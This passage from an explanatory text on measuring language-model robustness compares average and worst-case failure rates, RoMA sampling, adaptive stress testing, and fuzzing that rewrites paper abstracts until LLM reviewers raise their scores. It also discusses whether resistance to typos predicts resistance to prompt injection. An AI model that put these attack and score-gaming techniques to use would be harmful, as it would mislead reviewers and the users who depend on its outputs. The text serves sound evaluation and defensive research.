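An error rate measured on one team's variants may not carry over to another's. Frias tried to repair the similarity filter by taking word overlap into account. The repaired filter had a balanced accuracy of 75% on the original texts but 53% on separately written ones, close to the 50% expected by chance. Testers should therefore publish their variants along with the error rate. Zheng and colleagues call for public collections of validated relations, with their known limits and a standard measure of false alarms.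 They cite a study which found that many publicly shared, supposedly harmless edits to program code changed what the code did. Outsiders could not have found this out if the edits had been private.

A useful record would include the original input, the variant, the task, the expected result and each reviewer's verdict. Anyone who thinks the "rescind" pair is unfair could then remove it and every other disputed pair and recalculate the failure rate. If the rate barely changes, the disagreement over meaning has little effect on that result. If it falls close to zero, the model was probably responding to real changes in what the input asked for.

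## Average failure rate or worst case

Suppose the company wants to know how well its model handles typos in "cancel my subscription". The message has 20 letters, and a typo could replace each with any of 25 others, so there are 500 versions with one wrong letter. The company tests all 500. The model cancels the subscription in 499 cases and replies with a list of plans in the other.

This is a good result for ordinary customers, since few of them will make that particular typo. A security evaluator would call it a failure, because anyone who wants the wrong response can make that typo every time. The disagreement is over whether robustness means a low average failure rate or a correct response even in the worst case.

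### Two definitions

*Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) gives both definitions for models that classify inputs. Each starts with a neighbourhood, the set of variants close enough to the original input that the answer should stay the same.

- **Local robustness** means that no input in the neighbourhood changes the answer.
- **Probabilistic local robustness** is the probability that an input drawn at random from the neighbourhood leaves the answer unchanged.

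If f(x) is the model's answer to input x, and B is the neighbourhood of the original input x₀, the definitions are:

Local robustness: f(x) = f(x₀) for every x in B

Probabilistic local robustness: P(f(x) = f(x₀)), with x drawn at random from B

The company's model is not locally robust, but its probabilistic local robustness is 499/500, or 99.8%.

To test local robustness, the company only has to decide which variants belong in the neighbourhood, but to estimate the probability of failure it also has to decide how likely each variant is. Levy and colleagues' definition treats all variants as equally likely, but people who mistype tend to hit adjacent keys. If the bad version has an "m" in place of an "n", customers will produce it more often than once in 500 typos.

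Running every variant soon becomes impossible. A message with two wrong letters has 118,750 possible versions, and one with three has about 18 million. Formal verification software can sometimes prove that no bad input exists without trying them all, but it needs access to the network's internals, and its running time can grow exponentially with the network's size. For a large language model, a tester has to either sample the variants or search them for failures.

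### Estimating the average with RoMA

RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment) is a sampling tool built for image classifiers. Levy and colleagues adapted it to language models that classify text, such as film reviews. It works as follows:

1. Replace randomly chosen words in a sentence with words that have similar embeddings, to make up to 1,000 variants.
2. Run each variant and record the model's confidence in the runner-up class, the one with the second-highest score.
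3. Test whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve.
4. If they don't, rescale them with a standard formula (the Box-Cox transformation) and test again.
5. Use the fitted curve to calculate how often the runner-up would score high enough to win.

The curve allows RoMA to estimate failure rates too low to show up in the sample. Suppose the runner-up's confidence averages 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.06, and the runner-up wins when its confidence exceeds 0.5. That threshold is five standard deviations above the average, so the estimated failure rate is about 1 in 3.5 million, even though none of the 1,000 variants failed.

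This works only if the curve also describes variants outside the sample. Suppose one variant in 10,000 contains a word that raises the runner-up's confidence to 0.9. A sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of missing all such variants. The sampled scores could still fit a bell curve well, and RoMA would report a failure rate hundreds of times too low.

Levy and colleagues checked RoMA against exact counting, which divides a small network's input space into regions and measures the share where the network fails. On the six networks where the exact count finished within 24 hours, RoMA's estimate was within 1 percentage point of it. These networks failed on between about 11% and 95% of inputs, so an error of one point mattered little, but for a model that fails on 0.1% of inputs it would be ten times the failure rate.

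The researchers tested two saved versions of one language model, BERT-base, on 1,821 sentences from film reviews. BERT-base is a 2018 classifier with 110 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. When they replaced words, the better version kept its answer about 97% of the time. But its scores followed a normal distribution for only 82% of sentences, and the other version's for 75%. Some of the changed answers may also have been correct, since words with similar embeddings can have opposite meanings.

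To simulate typos, the researchers replaced single characters. The scores were not normally distributed even after rescaling, so RoMA's statistical guarantee did not apply. The estimate from 500 sentences was still close, at 94.44%, compared with 94.61% when they tested every possible replacement in all 1,821 sentences. Counting the failures in the same sample would probably have been about as accurate.

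The 94.61% average does not show how many sentences were locally robust. If every sentence failed on about 5% of its typos, none would be locally robust, but if about 5% of sentences failed on every typo and the rest on none, about 95% would be. Anyone who has run every replacement can count the sentences with no failures, and should report that number next to the average.

RoMA also needs a fixed list of classes and a confidence score for each. An agent that writes messages and calls tools has no such list, and some commercial APIs return only text. The company could have its model choose between "cancel" and "list plans", but that would test a simpler system than the one its customers use.

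### What 300 clean probes prove

A tester who sees only passes and failures can still put an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in 300 independent tests is (1 − p)^300. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so 300 tests without a failure put the rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. In general, when no test fails, the 95% upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of tests.

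That limit applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. If all 300 are rewordings of "cancel my subscription", they don't measure how the model handles refund requests. If they all come from three templates, they are not 300 independent tests. A 1% failure rate can also still be a lot, since a company with 50,000 requests a month could have 500 failures and remain within the limit.

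The result is much less informative about attackers. Suppose one in 10,000 of the injection probes that the company's software can generate would work. A random sample of 300 would have only a 3% chance of including one. An attacker needs to find just one and can then send it to every company that uses the model. Attackers can also write text that the software would never generate, which the 1% limit doesn't cover.

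Levy and Perl (2026) accept this restriction in *Bounding the Black Box*. They propose that regulators set a maximum failure probability for an AI system, as aviation authorities do for aircraft, and use RoMA to check whether the system meets it. They state that RoMA treats failures as random events and that its results do not cover malicious attacks.

Their proposal would be hard to carry out even for random failures. They suggest adopting aviation's limit of one in a billion and extending RoMA to average over many inputs, using Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error. Keeping that error below one in a billion with 99% confidence would take about 2 × 10^18 inputs. Even the simpler method of counting failures would take 4.6 billion tests without a failure.

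### Searching for failures that are also likely

Aviation engineers have tried to find rare failures with far fewer tests. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) tested software that calculates an aircraft's path from a list of waypoints. They counted a failure when a turn's length differed by more than 10 feet from the length implied by its angle and radius.

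Adaptive stress testing treats the search for failures as a game. The score for a route is roughly log(p) − d, where p is the probability of meeting those waypoints and winds, and d measures how far the software was from failing. More likely failures therefore score higher. The method uses Monte Carlo tree search, a technique from game-playing programs that explores many options and spends more time on the promising ones.

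The researchers ran 5,000 routes with each of four methods.

| How the routes were chosen | Failures | First failure |
|---|---|---|
| From a database of real routes | 0 | – |
| At random in a simulator | 5 | Run 128 |
| Cross-entropy method, another search technique | 24 | Run 249 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 4,394 | Run 61 |

None of the real routes tested failed, which puts the failure rate on real routes below 0.06%. The rate is probably far lower, because the published distance formula implies that the worst of these routes was off by only about two inches. But the simulator could place two waypoints in the same spot, which caused many of the failures, and testing more real routes might never have revealed this problem.

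Once the search found a failure, it kept trying similar routes, so many of the 4,394 failures are near-copies. They do not mean that the software fails 88% of the time, and counting distinct causes would be more useful to a tester. Random simulation also found its first failure fairly quickly, so the search's advantage was smaller than the totals suggest. Moss and colleagues report that the failures from adaptive stress testing were about ten times as likely as those from random simulation, but the formula they give divides log-likelihoods, which makes this figure hard to interpret.

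The company could use the same method on its customer messages. It could estimate p from how often each wording appears in its logs. It could estimate d by running each message ten times, since a model that succeeds on six of the ten runs is closer to failing than one that succeeds on all ten. The search would then favour common wordings that the model often gets wrong, which are the ones most worth fixing.

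In *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*, Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues applied adaptive stress testing to language models that drive a simulated car. The search could remove sensor readings, add noise, shuffle the details in the prompt, remove the worked examples or switch between a cautious and an aggressive driving instruction, giving 240 combinations. Its reward increased when the model's decisions became more erratic or more dangerous.

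This version mostly leaves out how likely each failure is. Losing one sensor counts the same as losing another, although the researchers note that a tester could penalise unlikely failures. A tester therefore learns which combinations of failures cause the model to make errors, but not which ones to expect on the road.

The searches that covered only a quarter of the combinations found erratic decisions in about 45% of those they tried, much the same share as the fullest searches found. Picking combinations at random should give that share too, so this figure alone doesn't show that the search helped. With only 240 combinations, a tester could also run them all.

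### Fuzzing model reviewers

Fuzzing is an older way to search for software faults, in which the tester feeds a program a stream of altered inputs and keeps altering those that cause problems. Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used it in *Breaking the Illusion of Review Reliability under Static Evaluation* to test language models that review scientific papers. They rewrote only the abstract, for instance by adding technical vocabulary, exaggerating the contribution or stressing how hard the work had been. A reliable reviewer should not raise its score for any of these changes.

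The reviewers looked safe when each kind of rewriting used one fixed set of instructions. Across 300 papers, most reviewers lowered scores slightly more often than they raised them. But low initial scores tended to rise, and high ones tended to fall.

Chen and colleagues see this as a weakness that the average hides. They argue that it can't be regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones, because they had turned off random sampling. But turning off sampling only makes the score for identical text repeatable. A paper may still have scored low because of a quirk in how the reviewer reacted to its exact wording, and almost any edit could then raise the score. Adding a blank line to the same abstracts would show how much of the pattern comes from such quirks.

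Their fuzzer, SCOPE, chooses a kind of rewriting, applies it to the abstract and reads the new score. If the score rises, SCOPE combines that kind of rewriting with another. If not, it switches to a different kind. The table shows the results for 93 papers and three reviewing systems. Each figure is the share of papers whose score rose minus the share whose score fell, using the best rewrite found so far.

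| Reviewer | SCOPE, 1 try | SCOPE, 10 tries | Ordinary paraphrasing, 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEA | +15% | +58% | +42% |
| OpenReviewer | −6% | +46% | +35% |
| TreeReview | −4% | +51% | +29% |

Much of the rise comes from having ten tries, as with repeated injection attempts. The paraphrasing search, which was not designed to flatter the paper, also did well after ten tries. SCOPE itself accounts for the remaining gap of 11 to 22 points. For OpenReviewer, the difference in average score gain between the two methods could be due to chance.

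The average gain after ten tries was also less than one point on a ten-point scale. Even a gain this small is a problem for a conference, because an author near the acceptance threshold can test ten abstracts and submit the best one. Both columns are useful, because the first shows roughly what an honest author who submits the first draft would get.

A search also tends to collect rewrites that change the paper's meaning, because improving its claims is an easy way to raise the score. Chen and colleagues filtered the abstracts for similarity and fluency, and readers judged the meaning unchanged 89% of the time. However, the readers saw only six randomly chosen pairs of abstracts. Readers should check the highest-scoring rewrites, since these are the most likely to have changed the meaning.

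### Whether search joins the two approaches

A search can disprove local robustness by finding one valid variant on which the model fails. For example, *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026) describes a search that renames the objects and actions in planning problems until even strong models fail. A search that finds no failures doesn't prove local robustness, because a better search might have found one. Conventional planning software gives the same plan whatever the names are, so its developers can guarantee robustness to renaming, which no amount of searching could establish for a language model.

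Search results also don't give a failure rate directly. *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that prompts edited to provoke false claims measure vulnerability under pressure, not how often users will see such claims. *ProbeLLM* (2026) describes a search that puts more effort into areas where failures recur. This can reveal a broad weakness, but a failure that recurs often in the search may not recur often in customers' messages.

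Importance sampling can estimate a failure rate from a biased set of tests. Suppose customers use a certain slang phrase in one message in 10,000, and the tester puts it in one test in 10. Each failure on that phrase then gets a weight of one thousandth in the estimate, so the tester can see plenty of rare cases without exaggerating their frequency. But very small or very large weights can cause problems. In the flight study, the cross-entropy method found failures so improbable that their weights were almost zero, and Levy and colleagues warn that a few samples with very large weights can dominate such an estimate.

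For accidents, search and sampling can work together because the search finds the rare failures and the weights measure how much they matter. Injection is different because the attacker chooses the input. A likelihood based on customers' messages would steer the search away from the strange text an attacker might write. The company could replace that likelihood with a measure of how difficult the attack is, such as how many attempts it takes and how much the attacker must know about the system. This would rank attacks usefully, but it wouldn't give the probability that someone will use them.

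### Whether ordinary robustness predicts injection resistance

The company could save a lot of effort if models that cope well with typos also resisted injections. *DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models on both. These were decision models, which pick an option or give a score without writing text.

The perturbations included misspellings, replaced words and rewritten sentences. Two other language models answered each altered item without seeing the correct answer, and a successful attack counted only if both still answered correctly. This check cut the attack success rate against Jev, the model used to develop the attacks, from 69.7% to 36.6%. The table gives the share of items on which at least one attack worked.

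| Model | Perturbation caused a wrong decision | Injection produced the attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|
| AutoTrust | 12.5% | 60.7% |
| OpenJEV | 12.8% | 82.5% |
| Liquid D1 | 19.5% | 23.2% |
| KEV | 20.0% | 18.3% |
| Bosun | 22.5% | 41.1% |
| Jev | 36.6% | 49.6% |

The two models that best resisted perturbations were the most vulnerable to injection. The rank correlation between the columns is −0.43, but with six models it would have to be beyond about ±0.89 to be statistically significant, so a moderate relationship in either direction is still possible.

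Lan and colleagues then ran a smaller selection of attacks on 30 models. The model with the lowest failure rate under perturbations (11.4%) still gave the attacker's answer in 55.3% of injections. In a similar test with images, the model with the lowest failure rate under perturbations (3.2%) followed 45.7% of the instructions added to its text prompt. But among the image models not used to choose the attacks, the one most vulnerable to perturbations was also the most vulnerable to instructions inside images. Robustness to perturbations therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to injected instructions, though the two may still be related.

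The study also provides little evidence about ordinary typos, because it compares resistance to two kinds of attack, and the researchers built the text perturbations as attacks on Jev.

Training experiments are another kind of evidence. If the same ability protected a model from both, training against one should help with the other. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested this on rerankers, which sort search results, and reward models, which score answers when other models are trained. They attacked each model by searching over character and word edits and by inserting unrelated sentences. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

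| Training | Reranker: edits | Reranker: inserted sentences | Reward model: edits | Reward model: inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special training | 94.2% | 21.1% | 93.3% | 2.33% |
| Against edits | 75.6% | 23.0% | 67.0% | 1.79% |
| Against inserted text | 96.2% | 0.20% | 85.0% | 0.03% |
| Combined | 80.8% | 0.32% | 62.7% | 0.03% |

Training rerankers against either edits or inserted text didn't protect them from the other attack. But reward models trained against inserted text became harder to fool with edits, so whether protection carries over depends on the type of model. The success rates for edits are high because each attack could run for up to 512 rounds and try 256 versions in each. Tamber and colleagues found that smaller budgets made the models look misleadingly robust.

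However, their inserted sentences were not instructions, and a reranker has no user-assigned task that an injection could make it abandon. No published study appears to report a correlation between language models' robustness to ordinary, randomly drawn changes and their resistance to injections adapted to each model.

An experiment to settle this would need about 30 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5. The tester would give every model the same randomly drawn, human-checked typos and rewordings, and rerun the original inputs to measure run-to-run noise. Attackers would spend equal time on each model. The analysis should compare models of similar ability, because a weak model may fail on typos and also lack the skill to carry out an injected instruction, which could hide a real connection.

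A correlation could still arise because careful developers work on both problems. To check, the tester could train copies of several models to handle typos, leave other copies unchanged, and attack them all again. If the trained copies resisted injections better, a simple typo test might give the company an early warning of injection problems. If not, the company would need a separate injection test to find them.
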